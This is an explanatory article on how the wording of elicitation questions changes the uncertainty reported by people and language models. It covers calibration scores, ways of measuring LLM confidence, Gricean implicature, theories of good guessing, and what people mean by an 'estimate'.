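# How the wording of a question changes the uncertainty that people and language models report

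## What an elicitation question measures

An elicitation question is one asked to learn what a respondent believes about an unknown fact and how sure the respondent is. Examples include "What is the population of Lagos?", "Give a range that you are 90% sure contains the population of Lagos", and "How likely is it that Lagos has more than ten million people?" Psychologists have put such questions to people for decades, and computer scientists have more recently put them to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Both people and models often give answers that imply quite different amounts of uncertainty when a question about the same fact is worded differently.

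### One belief, three kinds of answer

To compare a range with a percentage, researchers need a common scale. They usually use the subjective distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a respondent would give to all possible values of the unknown quantity. For example, someone who cannot recall the year Charles Darwin was born may still know that he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, as a grown man, so 1850 is very unlikely and 1760 seems too early. If she divided 100% among all the years according to how plausible she found each, the result would be her subjective distribution. Few people ever do this, and it is doubtful that anyone has a complete distribution in mind before a question prompts one. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) assumes that people do, and the assumption is useful because it lets researchers relate different kinds of answer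 to each other.

Questioners mostly want a single value, a range or a probability. A single value is the mean, median or peak of the answerer's probability distribution. A range is a pair of limits with a certain share of the probability between them. A probability is the share that falls on one claim, such as "before 1800".

The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman use Darwin's birth year as an example. Suppose a respondent's belief about the year is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1820 and a standard deviation of 15.6 years. She can describe this belief with a single value, a range or a probability. Her single value is 1820. Her 80% range should leave out 10% at each end. On a normal curve, those cutoffs are 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, or 20 years (1.28 × 15.6), so the range is 1800 to 1840. Her probability that Darwin was born before 1800 is 10%.

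Suppose a questioner asks her for an 80% range and she answers "1810 to 1830". Each end of that range is ten years, or 0.64 standard deviations, from the mean, and a normal curve has about 48% of its area within that distance. If her belief is still the one above, she has given a 48% range.

The answer doesn't show this. A scorer who takes it for an 80% range will set ten years equal to 1.28 standard deviations and get a standard deviation of 7.8 years. That is half the true figure, so the respondent will seem much surer than they are. The scorer will think they give a birth before 1800 about one chance in 200, when they actually give it one in ten. Darwin was born in 1809, which is inside the wider range and a year outside the narrower one.

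### Scoring the answers

A single miss is weak evidence about a respondent, because even ideal 80% ranges should miss the true value a fifth of the time. Researchers therefore ask many questions and compare the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value, with the nominal level, the probability specified in the question. A respondent is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often their answers are right, so a calibrated respondent's 80% ranges have a hit rate of 80%.

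People do much worse than that. Moore and Healy report that when participants in the standard experiment give 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the truth less than half the time. They call this overprecision and distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance (a student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three) and from wrongly ranking oneself above other people.

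Overprecision ordinarily means giving ranges too narrow for their nominal level, which describes answers. Moore and Healy also define it as a subjective distribution narrower than reality warrants, which describes beliefs. The Darwin case shows how the two can differ. If people with perfectly calibrated, normal-shaped beliefs all reported ranges half as wide as they should, their 80% ranges would contain the true answer 48% of the time and their 90% ranges 59%. For their 90% ranges to have a 50% hit rate, they would have to shrink them to about 41% of the proper width. That is a lot of shrinking, but a low hit rate alone cannot rule it out.

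The hit rate has another weakness. A respondent can give nine ranges that run from zero to a trillion and a tenth that is a hair wide, and score exactly 90% while telling the questioner nothing. Much the same trick works on the most common score for stated probabilities, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

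ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, aₘ the share of them that are right, and cₘ their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. For example, suppose someone answers ten trivia questions. She is 90% confident on five of them and gets four right, and 60% confident on the other five and gets two right. Her ECE is ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.4 − 0.6|, or 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which is divided by the ten questions to give a score of 0.225.

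A second respondent gives the same ten answers but writes "60%" beside every one. Six of the ten are right, so her ECE is zero, a perfect score. Her Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.225 of the first respondent, whose percentages are a bit too high but help a reader tell the good answers from the bad. Only the Brier score reflects that help. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with an old decomposition. The Brier score equals a term set by the overall share of right answers, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones. For the first respondent, these are 0.24, 0.025 and 0.04.

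Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated the lazy strategy of always reporting 0.5 on 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The strategy got an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is the Brier score for pure guessing on a two-way choice. So a drop in ECE after a change of wording could mean that respondents now track their own errors better, or only that they now give the same safe number every time. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores better.

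### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A researcher questioning a person has little besides the answers, but one questioning a language model can sometimes also see the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Only some companies let outsiders see these probabilities, so how a researcher can measure uncertainty depends partly on whether they are available.

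The easiest method is stated confidence. The researcher shows the model a question and an answer, asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and records the number the model writes. This works on any model that returns text. According to Lin and colleagues, the numbers tend to be high and round. They also worry that, because a model generates its confidence statement as it generates any other text, the numbers may match the success rate over thousands of questions without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular one.

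Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If those are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). For these three tokens, the geometric mean is 0.71.

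Averaging over length does not correct for paraphrase. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%. Someone who looks only at "Paris" will think the model is only 50% sure, when it gives 95% to that meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the problem as mixing linguistic variation with real uncertainty about meaning.

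In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic first had a model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then showed the model its own answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability of "(A)" as the next token. They called this probability P(True). Because each option has a fixed label, the probability isn't split among paraphrases, as it can be when a model answers in its own words.

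P(True) is still a response to a question, so reading a probability off the logits does not avoid the effects of wording. When the prompt had no worked examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt included twenty examples.

Researchers can request a range for a numerical question from a model, just as they can from a person. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using rough-estimate puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They measured how often the ranges contained the right answer, which work on models calls "coverage". For the small model GPT-4o-mini, they also requested a single whole number and used the token probabilities to build a set of likely replies, adding them from most to least likely until their combined probability passed 90%. The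 model's written 90% ranges contained the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the sets built from token probabilities. Because the researchers requested a range in one case and a single number in the other, the gap alone doesn't show that the model had more information about the answer than its written ranges conveyed.

The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and see how much the answers vary. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six of ten answers agree, so the score is 0.6. Researchers can group the answers by meaning first, so that paraphrases count as agreement. The method needs no access to token probabilities, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. It also misses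 consistent errors, because a model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores 1.0.

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that models are overconfident when they put their confidence into words, and that their judgments about language are less reliable than measures taken directly from token probabilities. These findings are a reason to prefer token probabilities as a predictor. They don't make token probabilities the model's real belief about the world, because token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next.

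### What a listener infers from the wording

One possible reason that phrasing matters, even when the fact in question stays the same, is implicature. An implicature is something a listener infers from how a speaker puts things, beyond the literal meaning. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term, and his *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives an example about uncertainty. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one hopes to visit a friend, C. She asks, "Where does C live?" and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." She will conclude that he doesn't know the town. He didn't say so, and he could cancel the inference by adding that he knows the town but has promised not to tell.

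The inference works because listeners assume that speakers are trying to cooperate. Grice sorted what they expect into four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

In the French example, the speaker would have to name a town to satisfy Quantity, but making one up would violate Quality. The vague reply makes sense if the speaker lacks the evidence for anything more exact, so the listener infers this.

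A respondent may likewise infer from the phrasing of an elicitation question how exact an answer the questioner wants. Calling this implicature stretches the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry notes that Grice defined implicature for statements, but that people also convey things by asking questions, in ways that are similar in many respects.

On this account, the respondent who says "1810 to 1830" may be as unsure as before but have narrowed her range because she thought the questioner wanted a usable answer. But the wording might instead have led her to consider fewer possibilities, so that her standard deviation really is 7.8 years. Her range is the same either way, so it would help to ask her how likely it is that Darwin was born between 1810 and 1830. She should say 48% if she narrowed the range to be useful and 80% if she is that sure.

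The two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) made this kind of comparison. Participants were overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the true value. This counts against the idea that people hold narrow beliefs and report them faithfully, but it does not show that implicature is the cause. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman explain the same pattern by how people draw on samples of what they know, without any role for conversation. The follow-up question about probability is also an elicitation question with its own wording. So for people and models alike, when a change in wording changes the answer, each experiment leaves open whether the belief changed or only the report.

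## Why wording can change the answer but not the belief

Unlike listeners in ordinary conversation, respondents to a survey or an experiment mostly can't ask what an unclear question means. Researchers standardize the wording so that everybody gets the same question, and an interviewer asked to explain a word may only reply "Whatever it means to you". Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that respondents then rely even more than usual on the assumption behind Grice's maxims, that the speaker is trying to cooperate.

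According to the pragmatic account of survey answers, respondents interpret an ambiguous question by assuming that the researcher had a reason for everything on the page. This includes features that researchers regard as mere layout, such as the numbers printed along a scale. Respondents choose the reading that makes sense of those features and answer accordingly, so a different layout can change their answer without changing their opinion.

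### What respondents read into a scale

In July 1988, interviewers in West Germany asked 1,032 adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The scale ran from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to 5 for the others. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of the first group chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% of the second. Respondents were randomly assigned to a scale, so the two groups should have been about equally successful.

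The researchers think the numbers changed what "not at all successful" meant. The phrase suggests an absence of notable success when it is next to a 0, but outright failure when it is next to a −5. Someone who has done all right in life, without major successes or failures, therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 and around the middle of the one that starts at −5.

People might also dislike giving themselves a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but two further experiments make it less likely to be the main cause. In one, 101 students filled in anonymous questionnaires, and the shift was about as large when they rated their parents as when they rated themselves. In the other, 22 students read a stranger's answer to a question about satisfaction with his health and estimated how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2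 visits if he had ticked −4 on the scale from −5 to 5, and 1.0 if he had ticked the equivalent 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. The sample is tiny, but these students had no reason to make themselves look better.

Inferences from layout can also change the belief. In a 1985 experiment that Schwarz describes, 132 Germans reported their daily television viewing by ticking a box. The share reporting more than two and a half hours was 16% when the boxes ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and 38% when the lowest box was "up to two and a half hours". Few people can add up their viewing, so they estimate, and they take the middle boxes to describe a typical viewer. The scale therefore gave them evidence about what they were estimating. Respondents who saw the lower set of boxes also said afterwards that television played a bigger part in their leisure time.

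The effect went away when respondents had reason to distrust the scale. In unpublished data that Schwarz reports, the boxes made no difference once respondents heard that the study was a trial of the boxes, or once students heard that the scale came from a survey of the elderly. He also cites a similar finding that leading questions about a car accident biased what people remembered when the questions came from the researcher, but not when they supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. These results are better evidence for the pragmatic account than the success ladder is, because if printed numbers simply pulled answers towards them, it shouldn't matter who chose the numbers.

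None of these experiments asked for a range, though. To apply the account to elicitation questions, we need to know what people think a questioner wants from a range and how much accuracy they will give up to provide it.

### Why a wrong range can seem better than a right one

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) started with the people who receive estimates, asking participants to rank estimates in order of preference. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, participants saw two ranges, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Ninety percent preferred "140–150", even though it did not contain the true number.

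The two researchers explain this with an accuracy-informativeness trade-off, in which listeners want a range that is both close to the truth and narrow enough to use. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measure accuracy by what they call the normalized error:

normalized error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range (or the speaker's best guess, if she gave one) and g the width. For "140–150" the normalized error is (159 − 145) / 10, or 1.4. For "50–300" it is (159 − 175) / 250, or about −0.06. A range contains the truth whenever its normalized error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the formula divides by the width, the same miss counts as a larger error when the speaker gives a narrower range. The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" are almost the same distance from 159, but the normalized errors are about 1.5 and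 14.

A wider range has a smaller normalized error but is less informative, and the model adds the two considerations together. Suppose a listener scores a range by adding the size of its normalized error to k times the natural logarithm of its width, with lower scores being better. "140–150" then scores 1.4 + 2.3k and "50–300" scores 0.06 + 5.5k. The narrow range scores better once k is above about 0.4, so a listener can prefer it without caring a great deal about precision.

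Speakers have reasons to go along with this preference. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can judge immediately how informative a forecast is, but may not learn whether it was accurate until much later, if ever. In the 1997 paper they gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, picking an interval from scales of varying coarseness. The second gave 95% ranges. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. The average widths of the ranges were 11.4, 13.2 and 12.9, with no significant difference between them, so people asked to be nearly certain gave ranges about as wide as those in the casual-conversation group.

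That result fits better with people following their conversational habits in the laboratory than with people studying each question for hints about what the researcher wants. People looking for hints should have noticed that they were asked for 95% certainty in one questionnaire and for comfort in another. The pragmatic account therefore requires the habit to be strong enough to override an explicit instruction.

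To reach a 95% hit rate, the median respondent in the 95% group would have had to make her ranges 17 times wider, and even the best respondent five times wider. If someone first guessed that the United States has 200 to 260 million people, a range five times wider would run from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times wider would start below zero. Yaniv and Foster's students said that such estimates would be worthless. The ranges people did give were still useful, because wider ranges went with larger errors. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading the width as a forecast of the size of the error.

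Research on memory offers similar evidence. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people who answer from memory adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) then studied what happens when people have no answer they consider both informative enough and likely enough to be right. Although respondents could be as coarse as they liked, they often gave answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence, especially when they knew little. This is close to a direct observation of what the pragmatic account requires, which is that speakers state things more exactly than they are sure of. Respondents could avoid the conflict when "don't know" was an option, but a questionnaire that demands a range for every item doesn't give them that option.

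### A formula for good guesses

Yaniv and Foster's measure of accuracy needs the true value, so it suits a listener who has since learned the answer. A speaker has to choose before anyone knows. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, are two philosophers with a theory of that choice. They say that a good guess p has the highest value of

P(p) × J^Q

P(p) is the probability the speaker gives to p. Q is the share of the possible answers that p rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much she values being informative. A false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth J^Q, so the formula gives the guess's expected value. If J is 1, only truth counts, and the best guess is one that can't be wrong. As J grows, it becomes worth risking error to say something more specific.

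Suppose three candidates are running for mayor, and a voter gives Adams a 45% chance, Baker 35% and Cole 20%. The answer "Adams" rules out two of the three candidates, so it is worth 0.45 × J^(2/3). "Adams or Baker" rules out one and is worth 0.80 × J^(1/3). "One of the three" rules out none and is always worth 1.

| Guess | J = 1 | J = 3 | J = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
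| Adams or Baker | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| One of the three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Naming one candidate beats naming two when J^(1/3) is greater than 0.80 / 0.45, or about 1.78, which happens when J is greater than about 5.6. When J is below about 1.95, the best guess is the empty one. The voter's beliefs are the same in every column, so two voters who agree about the odds can give different answers. One of them can even name a candidate she thinks will probably lose.

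The theory firmly predicts that "Adams or Cole" is never the best guess, whatever the value of J, because "Adams or Baker" is just as informative and more likely to be true. But Dorst and Mandelkern don't try to predict what a particular person will guess, and J can be any value from 1 up. The theory is hard to test on a single kind of question because a large enough J will account for a very low hit rate.

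The theory has more implications for changes of question. If someone asks the voter "Will Adams win or lose?", the two possible answers are equally informative, because each rules out the other, so she should give the more probable one, "lose". Her best guess about who will win is Adams, even though her best guess about whether Adams will win is no. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this result, and it seems to match how people talk. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues instead that an inquirer's guesses ought to cohere, and that theories of good guessing conflict with this requirement.

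### From candidates to ranges

The formula also applies to the respondent who puts Darwin's birth around 1820. Suppose she considers any year from 1770 to 1870 possible. The range to which she gives an 80% probability, 1800 to 1840, rules out 60% of that span and is worth 0.80 × J^0.6. The range 1810 to 1830 rules out 80% of the span, but she gives it only a 48% probability, so it is worth 0.48 × J^0.8. The narrower range is worth more when J is above about 13. When J is 10, the best range runs from about 1805 to 1835 and contains 66% of her probability. If she offers it as an 80% range, she will look overconfident, though her belief hasn't changed.

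With separate limits, the researcher instead asks for a year that the respondent is 90% sure Darwin was born after, and then for a year that she is 90% sure he was born before. Any reply to the first question is a single year that rules out every other reply, so "1800" and "1790" are equally informative as answers. She gains nothing by moving the limit inwards and has no reason not to report 1800, or 1840 for the upper limit. The theory thus predicts narrow ranges when one question asks for both limits and wider ones when the researcher combines two replies. Experiments do find higher hit rates with separate limits.

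The theory predicts this difference between the two formats only if respondents take the separate-limits question literally. Dorst and Mandelkern note that people can address a different question from the one they were asked. "Do you think it will rain?" is literally about a state of mind, but people usually treat it as a question about rain. A respondent might likewise treat a question about the year she is 90% sure of as a question about when Darwin was born. In that case "after 1800" tells the questioner more than "after 1790", and the respondent has the same motive to narrow her answer as before.

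The theory's measure of informativeness is also a problem. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, imagines a golf tournament that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning and Phil Mickelson 1%, with everyone else sharing the last 1%. "Woods" looks like a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson", however many others are playing. With J at 5, the formula also ranks "Woods" higher if there is one other player. But with about 157 or more other players, it ranks "Woods or Mickelson" higher, because each extra answer that both guesses rule out shrinks the difference between their values of Q. Similarly, in the Darwin example, if the respondent considers a span of 200 years instead of 100, and gives the extra years almost no probability, J must exceed about 165 for 1810 to 1830 to beat 1800 to 1840. It is hard to see why adding a century she thinks is so unlikely should matter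 so much.

Skipper replaces Q with the logarithm of the total number of answers divided by the number the guess leaves open. With natural logarithms, the narrower range is then the better choice once J is above about 2.1, whatever the span. The prediction that people will narrow their ranges therefore still holds after this correction, although the numbers don't mean much on their own.

Neither version of the formula includes the nominal level, so a respondent who only maximizes the value of her guess would give the same range whether the researcher asked for 50% or 99%. Hansson and colleagues found that people gave wider ranges when asked for higher levels, though not nearly wide enough. To fit this result, J would have to fall as the nominal level rises, which the theory allows but doesn't explain.

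### Explanations that need no listener

People might also give narrow ranges for reasons that have nothing to do with a questioner, such as ordinary sloppiness. Suppose the Darwin respondent aims for her 80% range of 40 years, but sometimes makes it ten years too narrow and equally often ten years too wide. The narrow range, 1805 to 1835, contains 66% of her probability, 14 points less than she intended, while the wide range, 1795 to 1845, contains 89%, only 9 points more. Probability is densest near the middle, so narrowing the range loses more of it than widening the range by the same amount gains. Her hit rate across these two ranges therefore averages about 78%.

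That effect is real but small. Even slips of 20 years in each direction, half the width of the range, lower the average only to 71%. Random error should also leave ranges about the right width on average, with too many very wide ones as well as too many very narrow ones. Yaniv and Foster's respondents would all have needed to widen their ranges at least fivefold, so random error can't be the main cause there.

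A second explanation is that people judge from the few examples they can recall. Hansson, Juslin and Winman suppose that someone who doesn't know the population of Burma thinks of a few other Asian countries whose populations she does know. If she is asked how likely a given range is to contain the answer, she reports the share of her examples that fall inside it, such as 25% if one in four does. If she has to produce a range herself, she takes its limits from the same examples. The researchers call this naive sampling because she treats a few cases as representative of all of them.

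The naivety causes little error when she judges a given range, because the share of a small random sample that falls inside the range is right on average, but it causes a lot when she produces the range herself. Suppose she recalls three countries and gives their smallest and largest populations as her 100% range. If Burma and those three are random draws from the same set, each of the four is equally likely to have the smallest or the largest population, so Burma falls outside her range half the time. In a simulation with 188 countries, Hansson and colleagues found a hit rate of about half for 100% ranges based on three examples.

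A small sample is usually less spread out than the population it comes from, and its centre is usually a little off. With four examples and normally distributed values, the narrower spread alone reduces the hit rate of a 50% range to 39%, and both errors together reduce it to 34%. The respondent is honestly reporting what her examples suggest, not adjusting her answer to please anyone.

The model thus predicts the drop in overconfidence that *Subjective Probability Intervals* found when people judged ranges instead of producing them. Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce ranges for the populations of countries and another 20 judge the probability that those same ranges were right. The judges were much less overconfident, but their probabilities were still about 10 percentage points too high, while the simulation had predicted almost no excess. When the judges then produced their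 own ranges, they were as overconfident as the first group. The judges' lower overconfidence doesn't favor the model over the pragmatic account, which also predicts it because "60%" is no more informative than "90%" as an answer to "How likely is it?"

The naive sampling and pragmatic accounts differ more over what happens when a researcher asks for the lower and upper limits in separate questions. Under naive sampling, a respondent who bases both limits on the same few examples should give the same range whether the researcher asks one question or two. Her range should improve only if the second question makes her search her memory further. Naive sampling also predicts better ranges from people who can recall more cases, while the pragmatic account predicts better ranges when people stop caring whether their answers are useful.

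*The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops the sampling model in full, and Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) tested it on single values. Across four experiments, a model in which people draw small samples when they answer, limited by short-term memory, fitted the data better than one in which they store a summary of the whole distribution. Participants sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew were the least probable. A speaker who follows Dorst and Mandelkern's formula would never do that when a more probable value was just as specific, so at least some guesses depend on what happens to come to mind.

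A third explanation is anchoring, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The respondent first thinks of a single value, such as 1820, and then moves away from it to find each limit. People tend to stop too early, so both limits end up too close to the starting point. This predicts that ranges will shrink if people have to state a best guess first. Yaniv and Foster's data give that prediction little support, since the group that wrote down a best guess before its plus-or-minus error gave ranges about as wide as the group that was asked only for 95% limits. Anchoring could still be correct if people think of a best guess even when they aren't asked for one, but then there is no reason to expect narrower ranges when they are asked.

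*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) offers a broader explanation, which is that people are too sure because they neglect many of the ways they could be wrong. The respondent in the Darwin example may never have considered that Darwin could have written *On the Origin of Species* at 40 or at 70. On this view, her belief is too narrow before she answers. Different wording could still change her answer by making her think of possibilities she had missed, but it would then change her belief too.

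These explanations are compatible. A respondent could recall four countries, set the limits carelessly and then narrow the range to make it sound useful.

### Whether the narrow answer is a mistake

If the pragmatic account is right, people give informative guesses when researchers request 90% ranges. An obvious objection to calling this reasonable is that the 90% is part of the literal request, so respondents don't need an implicature to interpret it. On the success ladder, "not at all successful" was vague, and respondents had to decide what it meant. But a respondent who understands what a 90% range is and still gives a 50% range has done the task wrong, even if the same answer would be welcome in ordinary conversation.

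Dorst's first reply to this objection, in an online discussion, was that most studies give participants no good reason to report true 90% ranges. Paying for each range that contains the right answer encourages enormous ranges. Paying for narrowness requires the experimenter to decide how much narrowness is worth. If the payment depends on the overall hit rate, people can game it by mixing enormous ranges with a tiny one. Dorst knew of no study that had solved this problem, and without a payment that rewards true 90% ranges, it is unclear whether participants lose anything by giving narrower, more informative ones.

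In theory, researchers could pay respondents in a way that makes an honest range their best answer. For an 80% range, they could deduct one point for each year of width and, if the truth falls outside the range, ten points for each year by which the respondent missed. Raising the lower limit by a year saves her one point for certain but loses her ten if Darwin was born before the new limit, so it is worth doing only while she thinks the chance of that is below 10%. Her best lower limit is therefore 1800, where her honest 80% range begins, and the same reasoning puts the upper limit at 1840. For a 90% range, the deduction per missed year would be twenty points. Respondents might not follow the arithmetic, though. Dorst expects that good incentives would make a difference, and he concedes that if they didn't, people would be showing at least a local failure of rationality.

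Dorst's second point was that balancing accuracy against informativeness may be a habitual skill, and that suppressing it for an experimenter may not be worth the effort. In the Stroop task, for comparison, people have to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they sometimes say "red" when the word "red" appears in black ink. Nobody concludes from this error that people are bad at reading, since it comes from a skill that serves them well almost everywhere else. Dorst admitted that his account doesn't explain why people don't keep the two steps apart, first working out how sure they are and then deciding what to say.

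The habit defence makes the error forgivable, but it is still an error. The defence also covers only the part of overprecision that comes from wanting to be informative, and there is evidence of another part. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, participants gave single values, and the researchers varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low. If the penalty per year for placing Darwin's birth too late is nine times the penalty for placing it too early, the respondent from the earlier example should lower her answer from 1820 to 1800, the point below which she puts 10% of her probability. People who are less sure should adjust further. The participants adjusted their answers less than their actual knowledge warranted. A wish to give a usefully narrow range can't explain this, because they had a reason to answer accurately and nobody had asked them for a range.

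## Asking for a single value: "estimate", "best guess", "most likely"

The respondent with the bell-shaped belief about Darwin's birth year could report 1820 whether the questioner wanted the mean, the median or the mode (the peak), because all three are the same on a bell curve. Many beliefs are lopsided, though, and their mean, median and mode differ.

### Three values for one belief

Suppose a programmer thinks a task will most likely take 10 days but could take 40 if something goes badly wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she considers only four durations possible.

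| Duration | Probability | Probability of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40% | 40% |
| 14 days | 25% | 65% |
| 20 days | 20% | 85% |
| 40 days | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 10 days, the most probable duration. The median is 14 days, the first point at which she is at least as likely as not to have finished. The mean is each duration multiplied by its probability, added up:

0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5 days

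If her manager asks for an estimate, she can honestly give any of these. The most useful one depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If only an exact answer is useful to him, she should say 10. If each extra day of error is equally bad, she should say 14, which will be off by 6.7 days on average, against 7.5 for 10 and 7.75 for 17.5. If the harm grows with the square of the error, she should give the mean, 17.5. The mean is also the only one of the three that he can safely add up across tasks. If he has twenty such tasks and adds up twenty answers of "10 days", he will plan for 200 days of work, when the average total is 350.

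The gap can be much larger than that. The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions and displays the median. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* calculates a mean of about 1.7 million monkeypox infections from a Metaculus forecast whose median was 250,000. The post is about how much monkeypox to "expect", which to a statistician refers to the mean. But the mean depends heavily on the far end of the distribution, which a few careless forecasters can distort, so a website has reason to show the median.

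### What people mean by "estimate"

Software companies estimate constantly, and their projects tend to have a distribution like the programmer's, with a long tail of overruns. For *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 42 companies in Eastern Europe and Asia to estimate the effort for two projects, without defining "estimate". The companies knew they weren't bidding for the work. They also gave probabilities that the actual effort would fall within various ranges above and below their estimate. Jørgensen used these to calculate how likely each company thought it was that the effort would exceed its estimate.

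For the more complex project, 36% of the companies put that chance above 80%. Another 28% put it between 41% and 60%, which is roughly what a median would give, and 13% put it at 40% or less. So some companies gave an "estimate" they were very unlikely to meet, while others gave one they would probably meet. Only a handful explained in their documents which kind of figure they had given.

Jørgensen then asked 423 developers directly. After estimating four tasks, they picked the description closest to what they had meant:

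| Meaning of "estimate" | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Hours needed if there are no major problems, or almost none | 37% |
| Most likely number of hours | 27% |
| Hours as likely to be too many as too few | 5% |
| Hours they are unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Hard to say, or something else | 22% |

The most popular meaning is a forecast that assumes things go well, not a mean, a median or a mode. The developers chose their descriptions afterwards, and Jørgensen acknowledges that many may not have known what they meant until asked. Developers with the same employer didn't agree either. At the company with the most participants, the 166 developers split in much the same way as the whole group.

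Asking explicitly for the "most likely" value doesn't always produce it. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, followed 32 projects at a Norwegian company and asked the person responsible for each to record the most likely effort. Most recorded something else, typically the most likely effort plus a safety margin, or the effort implied by a price already agreed with the customer. The six projects that did record the most likely effort overran it by 11% on average, while the 17 with a margin or an agreed price used 8% less effort than recorded. Once the researchers subtracted the stated margins, those 17 had also overrun, by about 10%, so the two groups had been about equally optimistic but had reported different quantities.

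People seem to have answered the question they usually get at work, which is what to plan for or charge. This fits the pragmatic account, but habit or office politics would explain it just as well. They would not have learned the distinction from the literature either. Grimstad and colleagues found no precise definition of an effort estimate in three popular textbooks, and only one of eleven surveys of estimation accuracy tried to define it.

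### What people report as a "best guess"

In all these cases the researchers had to infer the belief behind the figure. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, instead showed participants a distribution, told them that a number would be drawn from it at random, and asked for their best guess of that number. Most answers were close to the mean, median or mode, and the majority of those matched the mode. Only 5% of the forecasts were consistent with thinking in percentiles, such as the halfway point that defines the median.

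Their second experiment, *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (2019), changed the question while the participants still knew the distributions. Some participants guessed the next draw, some gave one guess meant to be as close as possible to the next six draws, and others were asked for the mean or median of the next six. Most guesses were near the mode in each of the first two versions, though people reported the mean or median more often when guessing for six draws. People asked for the mean or median moved their answers towards it, and did so more precisely if they were good with numbers.

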